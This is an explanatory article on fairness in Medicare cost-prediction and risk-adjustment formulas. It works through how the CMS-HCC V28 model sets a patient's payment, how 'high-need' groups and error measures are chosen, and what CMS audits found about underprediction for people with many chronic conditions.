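# Algorithmic fairness in patient cost prediction: uneven errors for high-need patients with complex chronic conditions

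## How predicted costs become payments

Patient cost prediction uses a statistical formula to estimate what a person's health care will cost over a coming period, usually a year. Public payers and health insurers use the estimates to decide how much to pay for each person's care. In this setting, algorithmic fairness is the study of whether the formula's errors fall evenly on different groups. Much of the concern is for high-need patients, who have several complex chronic conditions, frailty or disability, though studies define this group differently. If a formula underestimates their costs on average, whoever insures or treats them loses money.

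A well-documented case is Medicare, the public insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, publishes the full payment formula.

### From a visit to a payment

In traditional Medicare, a doctor or hospital treats a patient and then sends Medicare a bill, called a claim, that lists diagnosis and procedure codes, dates, and amounts. Medicare pays for each service after it is provided, so this system, called fee-for-service payment, requires no cost forecast. Millions of these claims, stored together, make up claims data.

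Under capitation, the payer pays a fixed sum per person per period before anyone knows what care the person will need, and the recipient keeps any surplus or bears any loss. In Medicare Advantage, the private branch of Medicare, CMS pays an insurer a monthly amount for each member, and the insurer pays the doctors and hospitals. By March 2024, half of all Medicare beneficiaries, 33.9 million people, belonged to such a plan, according to CMS's *Risk Adjustment in Medicare Advantage* (2024), a report to Congress. Some insurers pass part of the sum on to medical groups on similar terms, and the groups then carry the financial risk.

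Risk adjustment (called risk equalisation in the Netherlands) raises or lowers the capitation payment for each person according to their predicted cost. Without it, the payment would be the same for everyone, so a plan that attracted only the costliest patients would struggle to stay in business, while a plan with healthy members would make excess profits at public expense.

Before 2000, Medicare adjusted payments to private plans by age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution. According to CMS, this method explained about 1 percent of the variation in individual spending. Among people with the same characteristics, it paid no more for the sick than for the healthy. Since private plans had healthier members than average, Medicare overpaid them. In 2000, Medicare added the most serious diagnosis from any hospital stay to the formula. The new formula explained about 5.5 percent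 of the variation, but it penalized plans that kept their patients out of hospital, because it treated patients without an admission as healthy. The CMS-HCC model, in use since 2004, also uses diagnoses from outpatient clinics and doctors' offices.

An HCC, or hierarchical condition category, is a group of related diagnoses that carries one payment weight. For the current version, CMS sorted some 74,000 diagnosis codes into 266 categories and gave weights to 115 of those categories, which cover only about a tenth of the codes. CMS leaves out vague symptoms, passing complaints and conditions that doctors diagnose or code at their discretion, such as osteoarthritis, and uses the age and sex weights to account for their average cost. A diagnosis must come from a face-to-face visit with an accepted type of provider, and it counts once, however often a provider repeats the code.

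CMS estimates the weights by regression on people in traditional Medicare, for whom it has complete records of diagnoses and spending. A plan's payment therefore reflects what its members would be expected to cost in traditional Medicare, regardless of what the plan spends on them. The model is prospective, meaning it predicts next year's cost from this year's diagnoses, whereas a concurrent model explains a year's cost from that same year's diagnoses. Under the prospective model, a heart attack in March does not raise that year's payment, but it does raise the next year's.

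### One patient's payment, step by step

An invented patient, a 77-year-old woman, lives at home, qualified for Medicare by age and does not have Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Last year her doctors recorded diabetes with chronic complications, heart failure and stage 4 kidney disease. Her claims also include codes for diabetes without complications and, from a visit early in the year, the milder stage 3B kidney disease. CMS (2023) published the weights below for the 2024 CMS-HCC model, also called V28 after the version of its categories. They apply to people aged 65 and over who live in the community and do not have Medicaid. The dollar column shows each weight multiplied by $10,402.34, the average predicted cost in the reference population.

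| Item | Weight | Predicted yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 75–79 | 0.465 | $4,837 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications (HCC 37) | 0.166 | $1,727 |
| Diabetes without complications (HCC 38) | dropped | $0 |
| Heart failure, except end-stage and acute (HCC 226) | 0.360 | $3,745 |
| Kidney disease, stage 4 (HCC 327) | 0.514 | $5,347 |
| Kidney disease, stage 3B (HCC 328) | dropped | $0 |
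| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | $1,165 |
| Heart failure and kidney disease together | 0.176 | $1,831 |
| Count term for three HCCs | 0 | $0 |
| **Raw risk score** | **1.793** | **$18,651** |

(The dollar rows add up to one dollar more because of rounding.) A risk score is a person's predicted cost divided by the average, so this woman's expected cost is 79 percent above average before any further adjustment.

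The hierarchy drops two rows because it counts only the most severe category within a disease process. Without that rule, the milder codes would add 0.293 to the score, or about $3,048 a year, for diseases already counted. Greater severity does not always raise the payment. The three diabetes categories, which are divided by complication, all have a weight of 0.166, so the payment is no higher for a patient with severe acute complications than for one with none. Acute heart failure also has the same weight as ordinary chronic heart failure.

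The weights for unrelated diseases are added together, but some pairs of diseases cost more than the sum of their separate weights. The two interaction terms cover that excess and make up about 16 percent of this woman's score. The count term depends on how many weighted HCCs a person has. It is zero for up to four HCCs, 0.050 for five, and 0.728 for ten or more. Congress required an adjustment of this kind in 2016 as a correction for people with many conditions. Suppose she also had chronic lung disease (0.319) and an irregular heartbeat (0.299). Their interactions with heart failure would add another 0.078 and 0.077, and she would then have five HCCs, enough for the count term to apply. Her raw score would rise by 0.823 to 2.616, but the count term would account for only 0.050 of that increase.

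The same illness carries different weights for different patients because CMS fits separate regressions for people with full, partial or no Medicaid benefits, for those who qualify for Medicare by age or by disability, and for long-term residents of institutions. The woman with three HCCs would score 2.130 if she had full Medicaid benefits. If she had joined Medicare too recently to have a full year of records, CMS would ignore her diagnoses and use a demographic weight of 0.901, about half her score in the table.

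Two corrections turn the raw score into the score that CMS pays on. The first, normalization, divides by a factor that offsets the upward drift of scores over time and so keeps the average in traditional Medicare at 1.0; for 2026 CMS (2025) set it at 1.067. The second takes off 5.90 percent, the legal minimum, because private plans record diagnoses more intensively than doctors in traditional Medicare do. What remains multiplies a base rate. As a stand-in for that rate one can use the average monthly cost of a person in traditional Medicare, which CMS projected at $1,230.52 for 2026, a figure that reappears in CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026):

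- 1.793 ÷ 1.067 = 1.680
- 1.680 × (1 − 0.059) = 1.581
- 1.581 × $1,230.52 = $1,945 a month, or about $23,345 a year

The result exceeds the $18,651 in the table mainly because the base rate is in 2026 prices, while the weights are based on 2019 spending. A real plan's base rate depends on its bid, the amount it offers to accept for covering a person of average health. CMS compares the bid with a local benchmark. A plan that bids above the benchmark must charge its members the difference, and a plan that bids below it keeps 50 to 70 percent of the difference to spend on extra benefits or lower charges.

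### What the formula is meant to get right

This woman is unlikely to cost exactly $23,345. She may need a handful of clinic visits, or she may break a hip and cost several times the payment. In *Improving the accuracy of Medicare Advantage payments* (2022), MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, holds that the formula should be right on average for people with the same attributes but need not be right for each person. It separates the variation in spending that observable traits, such as age and chronic illness, can predict from the variation due to random events. The risk score should capture the predictable part, while the base rate already includes the average cost of the random part.

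By this standard, a model can fit individuals poorly and still be acceptable. V28 explains 12 to 19 percent of the variance in individual spending in each of the six community segments, and CMS publishes these figures for information only. CMS also cites the American Academy of Actuaries, which calls the prediction of individual expenditures "both impossible and unnecessary" because there would be nothing to insure if everyone's costs were known in advance.

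Individual health spending is hard to predict because most people cost little and a few cost a great deal. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, studied 4.4 million people aged 65 and over in traditional Medicare who did not have Medicaid. Their mean spending in the payment year 2019 was $8,345, but the median was $2,421. Three quarters of them cost $7,307 or less, so a plan paid the mean for every member would make money on more than three in four and lose heavily on some of the rest. The standard deviation, $18,581, was more than twice the mean.

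Diagnoses are concentrated too. In the same population, 42 percent had none of the weighted HCCs (under V24, the version before V28), 26 percent had one, 14 percent had two, 14 percent had three to five, and 4 percent had six or more. The invented patient, with three, would be in roughly the sickest fifth. These shares probably understate the burden of illness in Medicare as a whole, because Reitsma and colleagues excluded people under 65 and everyone with Medicaid.

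Extreme costs can also distort the weights. In a simplified example from MedPAC, a 75-year-old with four HCCs and costs of $1.5 million joins the data. Splitting those costs across the age weight and the four HCC weights assigns about $300,000 to each. In a category with 10,000 other members who average $3,000, this raises the average only to $3,030. In a category with 100 other members, the same arithmetic would nearly double the average, to about $5,940. This is one reason CMS wants a large sample for every category it pays for, and why a formula cannot simply give each rare combination of diseases its own weight.

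For some groups the regression delivers accuracy on average automatically. Least squares regression chooses the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. When a trait enters as a yes-or-no variable with a weight of its own, the errors of the people who have the trait must cancel out in the data behind the regression:

Σ (actual cost − predicted cost) = 0, summed over everyone with the trait.

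Predicted costs therefore match actual costs on average for people with stage 4 kidney disease, and for women aged 75 to 79. Where CMS gives several categories the same weight, as it does with the stages of dementia, the match is guaranteed only for those categories combined. It is not guaranteed for a group that the formula does not define, such as people with heart failure who cannot bathe without help. CMS acknowledges that the formula may over- or underpredict costs for smaller groups whose defining traits it leaves out, or whose health differs greatly from the average. MedPAC's phrase "the same attributes" does not specify which attributes should count, so a formula can meet the standard for every group it defines and still fail it for high-need patients whom it does not identify as a group.

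A plan can act in advance on a predictable shortfall, but not on bad luck. If people with some visible trait cost $25,000 a year on average and bring in $23,345 in payments, the plan can expect to lose about $1,655 a year on each of them. It therefore gains by discouraging them from enrolling, for instance by setting high copayments for specialist visits. Economists call this risk selection, and how much plans practice it is an empirical question.

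### The version in force

CMS began basing Medicare Advantage payments on V28 in 2024, using a blend of one third V28 and two thirds the older model. The memo *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (Shapiro, 2025) set V28's share at 100 percent for 2026. CMS uses a separate formula for people on dialysis. For now, it also uses a separate formula for organizations in PACE, a program of all-inclusive care for frail older people, and a model from 2017 still determines 90 percent of their 2026 scores.

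Reconstructing a 2026 payment requires knowing which months of diagnoses it used. Payments from January used diagnoses from July 2024 to June 2025. According to Shapiro, CMS switched to diagnoses from all of 2025 around July and corrected payments for the earlier months, but it will not settle the final scores until around June 2027. An audit that uses the initial scores may therefore count shortfalls that later corrections remove.

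CMS announced on April 6, 2026 that it will keep using V28 in 2027, with a normalization factor of 1.079 and the same 5.90 percent deduction. With unchanged diagnoses, the invented patient's payment score would fall from 1.581 to 1.564, but at the projected average cost of $1,297.74 a month, her plan would receive more, about $2,030 a month.

CMS had proposed to re-estimate the weights from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending, but it dropped the plan for 2027 to give the market more time to adjust to V28, according to its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off* (2026) identifies this decision as the main reason final payment rates for insurers were higher than proposed. Payments in 2027 will therefore rest on the relation between illness and cost in 2018 and 2019, although CMS found that its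 models predict less accurately as they age. *A Vision for Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment*, a Duke-Margolis white paper of September 2026, describes the whole system as designed around the data and technology of two decades ago, and outdated weights would be one symptom of that.

One rule does change in 2027, and it concerns which diagnoses count in the formula. Insurers search medical charts for conditions that no claim mentions, and they have been able to submit these without linking them to a particular visit. From 2027, such "unlinked" diagnoses will count only for people who have switched insurers, and diagnoses from audio-only visits will not count. CMS expects the change to lower payments by 1.53 percent on average, but the effect on one person can be far larger. If the invented patient's heart failure appeared only in an unlinked chart review, her score would no longer include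 the weight for heart failure or either interaction term. Without any change in her health, her raw score would fall from 1.793 to 1.145, and the monthly payment from about $2,030 to $1,295.

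## Choosing the patient groups and the error measures

A payment formula can be accurate for high-need patients under one definition of "high-need" and underpay by thousands of dollars under another. Two error measures applied to the same predictions can also rank two models in opposite orders. An auditor should therefore choose the patient group and the error measure before seeing any results.

### Who counts as high-need

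Davis, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defining Complex Patient Populations*, applied 25 definitions of complex patients to the 3.1 million adult members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health plan. Nearly a third of the members met at least one definition. The narrowest, age 65 or over with at least five signs of frailty, covered 1,583 people, and the broadest, total costs above the 80th percentile, covered 622,560. Davis and other colleagues also collected 90 published definitions. Better Care Playbook's *Using Population Identification Strategies to Tailor Care for Individuals with Complex Needs* (2021) reports that 83 percent of these used past cost or use of services, and 39 percent used health conditions. Depending on the definition, a "frequent" user of acute care may be someone with one hospital stay in a year or someone with four emergency visits.

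Some studies of cost prediction use the need categories in *Segmenting high-cost Medicare patients into potentially actionable cohorts* (Joynt, Figueroa and colleagues, 2017). Each person in traditional Medicare goes into the first of six groups that fits. People under 65, who have Medicare because of disability or kidney failure, form the disabled group. People aged 65 and over are classed as frail elderly if their claims contain two or more signs of frailty, such as codes for falls, muscle weakness or pressure ulcers. Everyone else is major complex, minor complex, simple chronic or relatively healthy, depending on their chronic conditions. Nine conditions that account for most spending and illness count as complex, including heart failure, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and dementia.

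Joynt and colleagues used 2011 claims to form the groups, then checked which patients were in the costliest tenth in 2012. That tenth included 46.2 percent of the frail elderly, 14.3 percent of the disabled group, 11.1 percent of the major complex group, and less than 5 percent of each of the other three groups. Need and cost therefore overlap only partly, since almost nine in ten people with major complex illness were not among the most expensive patients a year later.

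Later users of the scheme have set different thresholds for the major complex group. In the National Academy of Medicine's *Effective Care for High-Need Patients* (2017), a major complex patient has at least two complex conditions or at least six others. *Healthcare utilization and costs among high-need and frail Mexican American Medicare beneficiaries* requires at least three complex conditions or at least six others. Morid and Sheng (2025), in *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models*, require at least three complex conditions *and* at least six others. They count the major complex, frail and disabled groups as high-need, and these groups make up 44 percent of their main sample. The 77-year-old woman whose payment was calculated earlier has diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. If she has no other conditions, she is major complex under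 the first two definitions. Under Morid and Sheng's definition, read literally, she fits no category, because their minor complex group allows at most two complex conditions.

The scheme also has gaps. Ashish Jha, one of its designers, acknowledged that it does not single out people with advanced illness or near the end of life. It lists cancer as a noncomplex condition, so a 70-year-old whose only diagnosis is cancer counts as simple chronic unless the claims also show frailty. The disabled group includes everyone under 65 in Medicare, however stable their health. Sorting people this way also takes clinical expertise and hundreds of codes, so Morid and Sheng offer an alternative, an index of how varied a patient's claims are.

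Counting conditions is simpler, but it selects a very large group. About 79 million American adults, 30 percent, have three or more chronic conditions, according to the National Academy of Medicine, and many of them have their conditions under control. In the Medicare data behind the current payment formula, CMS found that 69 percent of people had four or more chronic conditions and 37 percent had seven or more. These figures depend on what counts as chronic. For each category of conditions, CMS tested whether most of the recorded diagnoses were for chronic illness, whether most people in the category were in it again the next year, and whether the category's weight in a prospective model was more than 0.8 times its weight in a concurrent one. Clinicians decided when the tests disagreed. A count also gives high cholesterol the same importance as heart failure, and it misses people disabled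 by a single severe disease.

Past cost is easy to find in claims data, but it doesn't separate lasting need from one-time events. According to the National Academy of Medicine, only 42 percent of Americans in the top tenth of spending kept spending at a high level over two years. Amodeo, Kowalkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Using Medicare Data to Inform Intervention and Care Delivery*, followed 799,205 members of one insurer's Medicare Advantage plans for four years and divided the costliest tenth by how long their high spending lasted. Heart attacks and hip fractures drove costs among patients with a single period of high spending. The persistently expensive patients were younger, at 67.8 years on average, and took more medications. Patients between these two groups were older and had more chronic conditions and frailty. Defining the patient group by past cost therefore includes a healthy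 person who broke a hip but leaves out a seriously ill person who received little care last year.

The Commonwealth Fund's *High-Need, High-Cost Patients* defines high-need adults as people with three or more chronic diseases and a functional limitation, which means difficulty with everyday tasks such as bathing, dressing or shopping. This definition narrows the 79 million to about 11.8 million, or 5 percent of adults. Their care cost more than $21,000 a year on average, nearly three times as much as care for people with three or more conditions and no limitation, and their spending was more likely to stay high. The 77-year-old would not qualify if she manages her daily tasks alone, and neither would a young adult who was paralyzed in an accident but has no other illness. Claims do not record functional limitations, which is the main obstacle for an auditor. CMS has to get this information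 from a survey, so a test on this group can cover only the people who answered.

### Two traps in forming the groups

Even the best possible formula fails a check that compares payments with costs for the people who turned out to be expensive. Suppose that 1,000 people are alike in everything anyone could know in advance. During the year, 100 of them suffer a serious event and cost $64,000 each, while the other 900 cost $4,000 each. The right prediction for every one of them is the average, $10,000. If an auditor then groups them by actual cost, the predictions equal 16 percent of actual cost for the expensive tenth and 250 percent for the rest. No insurer could have gained by avoiding the 100 expensive people, because nobody could have identified them in advance.

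The same pattern appears in real data. When CMS sorted people by actual cost under V24, the older Medicare formula, the lowest tenth cost $20 on average and the highest $64,547. The formula overpredicted costs for the lowest eight tenths and underpredicted them for the highest two, a pattern that CMS calls "almost inevitable". To avoid this, the auditor must define each group by information that exists before the payment year begins, such as the previous year's cost. Grouping people by whether they have a heart attack during the payment year also sorts them by outcome, even though a diagnosis defines the group.

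CMS instead sorts people into tenths by predicted cost, and the current formula, V28, predicts within 3 percent of actual costs in every tenth. This test is legitimate but easy to pass. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, point out that anyone can calibrate any model to match average costs in each tenth. The test also cannot detect errors that differ between people with the same predicted cost, such as those who can walk unaided and those who cannot.

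The other mistake is to check a model by its average error for a group whose shared trait has its own freely estimated weight. As described earlier, least squares makes that group's errors cancel out in the fitting data, so the average prediction will be accurate there even if the model is faulty.

Suppose that among 1,000 people with heart failure, 200 cannot bathe without help and cost $30,000 on average, while the other 800 cost $15,000 on average. A formula that includes heart failure but not the need for help predicts $18,000 for each of the 1,000. Total predicted cost equals total actual cost, so an audit of the heart failure group as a whole would show no error. Yet predicted cost is 60 percent of actual cost for the 200 who need help and 120 percent for the other 800.

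The guarantee does not hold when a category's weight is constrained. Under V24, predicted cost for people on dialysis was only 84.3 percent of actual cost, even though dialysis had its own category, because CMS had forced its weight to equal that of acute kidney failure. The guarantee also does not hold when the auditor applies the weights to a later year or to an insurer's own members, or for most machine learning methods. In those cases, even a group included in the formula is worth testing.

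If the formula's own categories miss many of the patients of interest, the auditor needs a definition from outside the formula. Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, studied people with mental illness or substance use disorders in a sample of 100,000 privately insured Americans. The formula's categories would have identified 2.6 percent of the sample, while a fuller classification of the same diagnosis codes identified 13.8 percent, so the formula missed most of this group. *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression*, a Dutch study, groups people by how they describe their own health rather than by claims. It reports results for these groups separately from results for groups that the formula already flags.

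### What each measure leaves out

In the formulas below, Y is a person's actual cost, P is the predicted cost, n is the number of people in the group, and M is the mean actual cost of everyone in the calculation. The sign Σ means a sum over those people.

- Net compensation = Σ(P − Y) ÷ n
- Predictive ratio = ΣP ÷ ΣY
- R-squared = 1 − Σ(Y − P)² ÷ Σ(Y − M)²
- Mean absolute error = Σ|Y − P| ÷ n
- MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) = 100 × Σ(|Y − P| ÷ Y) ÷ n
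- Total overpayment = Σ(P − Y), over people with P above Y
- Total underpayment = Σ(Y − P), over people with Y above P

Net compensation expresses a group's prediction error in dollars per person, and the predictive ratio expresses the same error relative to actual cost. Net compensation equals the predictive ratio minus 1, multiplied by the group's mean actual cost. The ratio alone doesn't show how much money is at stake. CMS regards a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10 as reasonably accurate, but a percentage range like this allows larger dollar errors for more expensive patients. A ratio of 0.90 means a loss of $300 each for people who cost $3,000 and $4,000 each for people who cost $40,000.

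Neither figure shows how errors vary within the group. Medicare's pre-2000 formula could have predictive ratios close to 1 for every age and sex group, even though it ignored diagnoses and, as CMS notes, left insurers considerable scope for risk selection.

Zink and Rose also compare the group with everyone else, using the mean residual difference, which is the group's net compensation minus that of all other people. This difference is zero when a formula underpays by the same amount for everyone, so it should be reported with net compensation. They also use the covariance between group membership and error. Apart from its sign, the covariance equals the mean residual difference multiplied by the shares of the population inside and outside the group. It can therefore be small for a small group even when the insurer loses a lot of money on each member.

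R-squared is the share of the variation in individual costs that a model explains. Van de Ven and van Kleef (2024) argue in *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research* that it is a poor guide to selection incentives. Because it squares each error, one person with a loss of a million euros counts as much as a million people with losses of 1,000 euros each. The highest achievable R-squared is also unknown, since much of the variation is unpredictable. Estimates from 1970s data put the predictable share at roughly 20 to 25 percent, but recent Dutch models explain 30 to 35 percent and still underpay for chronically ill people.

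R-squared can also barely change when a formula becomes fairer to a group. In one Dutch test, adding socioeconomic characteristics eliminated the average gains and losses on the groups concerned, but R-squared rose only from 0.3438 to 0.3440. Dutch evaluators have nonetheless reported R-squared since 1993. According to *A framework for ex-ante evaluation of the potential effects of risk equalization*, they revised their evaluation framework after a 2017 symposium, amid concern about selection against people with chronic diseases.

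Mean absolute error does not square the errors, so extreme costs influence it less. Its weakness is that predicting the median minimizes it, and median health spending is far below the mean. In the Medicare population that Reitsma and colleagues studied, predicting the median of $2,421 for everyone would give a smaller mean absolute error than predicting the mean of $8,345, but it would leave plans 71 percent short of the money they needed. Cummings' prediction measure, common in Dutch studies, rescales absolute error to resemble R-squared and has the same weakness.

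MAPE usually stands for mean absolute percentage error, but Dutch researchers use it for mean absolute *prediction* error, which is another name for mean absolute error. The MAPE of about 1,977 that *Improving risk equalization using information on physiotherapy diagnoses* reports for the 2016 Dutch formula is therefore an amount of money per person.

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual cost, so it exaggerates errors when that cost is near zero. If a model predicts $3,000 for someone who costs $20, the error is 14,900 percent. If it predicts $20,000 for someone who costs $40,000, the error is only 50 percent, although the dollar error is almost seven times as large. MAPE is undefined for people who cost nothing, so analysts have to drop them or alter their costs. An auditor should find out which they did, since this choice can change the result more than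 the choice of model does.

MAPE also favors predictions that are too low. When predictions are positive, the error from an underprediction is always less than 100 percent of actual cost, while the error from an overprediction has no limit. Suppose two people cost $1,000 and $39,000. Predicting the correct average of $20,000 for both gives errors of 1,900 and 49 percent, for a MAPE of 974 percent. Predicting $1,000 for both gives a MAPE of only 49 percent, yet payments based on that prediction would total $2,000 against costs of $40,000.

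Morid and Sheng report total overpayment and total underpayment as economic outcomes. Both totals follow from two measures already on the list, because overpayment minus underpayment equals n times net compensation, and their sum equals n times mean absolute error. Most of both totals can be due to chance, which a better formula could not remove. In the example of 1,000 identical people, even the best possible model underpays by $5.4 million and overpays by $5.4 million, on total costs of $10 million. A fall in these totals is an improvement only if the group averages remain right.

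### Mean error and spread of error

Suppose a plan has 1,000 healthy members who cost $3,000 each on average and 100 high-need members who cost $40,000 each on average. Total costs are $7 million, which is also the payer's fixed budget. Model A predicts $36,000 for each high-need member, which leaves $3,400 for each healthy one. Model B predicts both averages correctly, but its individual errors in the high-need group have a standard deviation of $30,000.

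| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive ratio, healthy | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Predictive ratio, high-need | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Net compensation, healthy | +$400 | $0 |
| Net compensation, high-need | −$4,000 | $0 |

Model A's ratio for high-need members is just inside the range that CMS considers reasonable, but a plan can expect to lose $4,000 on each of them. The expected loss per person stays the same however many the plan enrolls, so a plan with 10,000 high-need members can expect to lose $40 million. The $400 gain on each healthy member gives the plan a reason to recruit healthy members instead.

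Model B's errors average out as the group grows. If they are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the average error is the individual figure divided by the square root of the number of patients:

- For 10,000 patients: $30,000 ÷ √10,000 = $300 each
- For 25 patients: $30,000 ÷ √25 = $6,000 each

A large insurer with 10,000 high-need members would typically finish within about $3 million of break-even on costs of $400 million. A medical practice that accepts the same payments for 25 such patients could easily finish $150,000 over or under on costs of $1 million. Breaking even on average doesn't help much if one bad year closes the practice. This chance variation is larger than Model A's built-in loss of $4,000 per patient only when the group has fewer than about 56 patients.

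The independence assumption is optimistic, because a new drug or an epidemic can raise many patients' costs at once, and pooling does not remove that kind of error. Costs are also skewed, so most small practices would come out slightly ahead in a given year and a few would have large losses.

Shenfeld and colleagues make a related argument about plans. Even when a model's predictive ratio is 1 overall, it can be far from 1 for a population the size of a typical plan. Assuming that costs follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, they separate the variance of the ratio into a part due to outliers, which no model can change, and a part that shrinks as R-squared on the logarithm of cost rises. They therefore favor that measure. However, it measures proportional errors, so confusing $20 with $40 counts as much as confusing $20,000 with $40,000, even though payments are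 in dollars.

Ranking models by a single score for individual accuracy can put the wrong one first. Suppose Model A's errors have a standard deviation of only $10,000 around its average shortfall. Its typical error for a high-need member (the root mean squared error) is then about $10,800, against $30,000 for Model B. Model A would rank first by R-squared, even though it underpays for high-need patients as a group. It would be better to keep Model A's detailed predictions and correct their average.

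### What fairness requires

A common definition of fairness for many algorithms requires the same average prediction for each group. Zink and Rose reject it for payment formulas because people with greater needs cost more. Paying the same for both groups in the example would give a plan about $6,364 per person, which is far too much for healthy members and far too little for the rest. The serious disagreement is over prediction errors and the cost figures themselves.

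Under one standard, the mean error should be equal across groups. If the budget exactly covers total costs, mean errors in dollars can be equal only if they are zero for every group. The argument for this standard is that an insurer that expects to lose money on a group has an incentive to practice risk selection, even if it does not know who the individual members are. Model A fails this standard, and Model B meets it.

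Specialists agree that one purpose of risk equalization is to remove predictable gains and losses on groups, but they disagree about how far to take this. In *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* (2022), van de Ven, Hamstra and colleagues describe a Dutch attempt to settle the question, which ended without consensus. On the strictest view, every applicant should be an equal financial risk, so the formula should account for every trait that insurers may not use in setting premiums, including region and the prices of local providers. Other experts would limit this to protect efficiency, or would adjust only for "objective health". They argue that paying insurers more for recorded illness or heavy use of services can encourage both and weaken the incentive to prevent disease. Van de Ven and colleagues reply that regulators usually count these drawbacks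 but overlook the efficiency gained when insurers compete by improving care instead of by selecting profitable customers.

Most of the Dutch experts preferred to treat efficiency as a constraint. The 25 international and 50 German specialists split roughly evenly between the strict view and two versions that give weight to efficiency. There was less disagreement about high-need patients, since there was consensus in the Netherlands that formulas should not underpay for chronically ill people. The contested traits included lifestyle, migration background and choice of deductible.

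Under a stricter standard, the spread of errors must also be equal across groups. An insurer that expects to break even on two patients may still prefer the more predictable one, because it must hold financial reserves against uncertainty. Van de Ven and colleagues note that the costs of reserves and of bearing risk are higher for high-risk members, and that Dutch and Swiss equalisation payments do not cover them. An article included in a thesis by Oskam (2026) treats unequal spread in the costs left over after risk equalisation as a potential source of selection incentives. Unequal spread matters most to small organizations, as the 25-patient practice illustrates.

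A formula has no good way to equalize the spread of errors across groups. High-need patients' costs vary more for reasons nobody can foresee, and making predictions worse for healthy people would equalize the spread without helping anyone. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, call this levelling down. In their study of diabetes prevention, enrolling a random 5 percent of people narrowed the gap between ethnic groups, but only by leaving the groups worse off. CMS holds that insurers are in business to pool unpredictable costs. That is persuasive for an insurer with 10,000 high-need members but much less so for a practice with 25. An audit should therefore measure spread at the size of the organization that bears the loss, but the remedy is larger pools or shared losses.

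A third position is that payment should follow need. Every measure in this section treats recorded spending as the correct target, and Zink and Rose acknowledge that this target may itself be biased. If the high-need members in the example cost $40,000 but should have received another $4,000 of home care, Model B leaves that care unfunded even though its predictive ratio is 1. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues judge a model by how much each group benefits from its use, which comes closer to what patients care about. But their method applies to yes-or-no decisions about treatment and requires an estimate of how well the treatment works. A payment formula would need a comparable estimate of the cost of appropriate care, and claims record only the care people received.

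Raising payments to the level of need also does not guarantee that patients get the missing care. An insurer that receives $44,000 for a member who costs $40,000 can keep the difference, although it would then have a reason to attract such members. Anyone who sets payments by need must defend the chosen amount and check how plans spend it. Equal mean error does not resolve either issue, but an auditor can test for it with data that payers already hold.

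## What audits of payment formulas have found

The 21st Century Cures Act requires CMS to publish predictive ratios, which compare predicted with actual costs, for people grouped by how many chronic conditions they have. In the agency's December 2024 report to Congress, the current formula, V28, underpredicts costs by 9 percent for people with ten or more chronic conditions. For people with ten or more of the conditions that carry a payment weight, its predictions match average costs almost exactly. The common claim that Medicare underpays for high-need patients is therefore true of only some groups and formula versions.

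### Ten chronic conditions or ten paid conditions

CMS tested V28 on 28.2 million people in traditional Medicare, using 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. It tested the previous version, V24, on a similar number of people, using 2014 diagnoses and 2015 spending. The table leaves out people with kidney failure and those too new to Medicare to have a full year of diagnoses.

| Chronic conditions | People (V28 data) | Mean actual cost (V28 data) | Predictive ratio, V28 | Net compensation, V28 | Predictive ratio, V24 | Net compensation, V24 |
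|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 million | $2,905 | 1.497 | +$1,443 | 1.368 | +$1,046 |
| 1–3 | 6.2 million | $5,166 | 1.171 | +$884 | 1.098 | +$498 |
| 4–6 | 9.0 million | $8,337 | 1.050 | +$413 | 1.016 | +$135 |
| 7–9 | 6.1 million | $13,638 | 0.964 | −$488 | 0.965 | −$484 |
| 10 or more | 4.3 million | $26,434 | 0.909 | −$2,408 | 0.938 | −$1,623 |

If a plan's members cost what similar people cost in traditional Medicare, the plan can expect to gain $1,443 on a member with no chronic conditions and lose $2,408 on a member with ten or more under the V28 payment formula. People with ten or more conditions made up 15 percent of the test population, and the total shortfall for this group is at most $10.5 billion a year in 2019 prices.

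CMS calls the errors for people with seven or more chronic conditions "slight under prediction". The ratio of 0.909 is just above its 0.90 threshold for reasonable accuracy. For the 3.3 million people in the last row who have no Medicaid benefits, the ratio is 0.899, and predicted costs fall short by $2,495 per person.

V28's predictions are close to actual costs when CMS groups people by predicted cost, but this grouping does not reveal the shortfall for people with many illnesses. In the tenth of people with the highest predictions, the ratio of predicted to actual cost is 1.004 under both versions. Among the 30,826 people in the top 0.1 percent, V28 predicts an average of $117,538, less than 3 percent below the actual average of $120,949.

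The ratios are even closer to 1 when people are grouped by number of paid conditions. For people with ten or more, V28's ratio is 1.001 among those aged 65 and over, who cost $68,124 on average, and 0.998 among those under 65. For people with full Medicaid benefits and ten or more paid conditions, mean predicted and actual costs are both $85,422.11.

The match to the cent occurs because V28 includes count terms for people with many paid conditions, and least squares makes the errors sum to zero for any group with its own term. Grouping people by chronic conditions is a harder test because it also counts 60 chronic categories that have no payment weight.

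In the V28 data, about 149,000 people had ten or more paid conditions, while 4.3 million had ten or more chronic conditions. An audit that defines high need by paid conditions rather than chronic conditions therefore covers about one-thirtieth as many people.

All these ratios come from the data that CMS used to set the weights, so they measure how well the formula fits 2019, not how well it predicts 2026. They also describe people in traditional Medicare, so they cannot show how much a particular plan, with its more intensive coding, earned or lost on its sickest members.

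### Where the shortfall is largest

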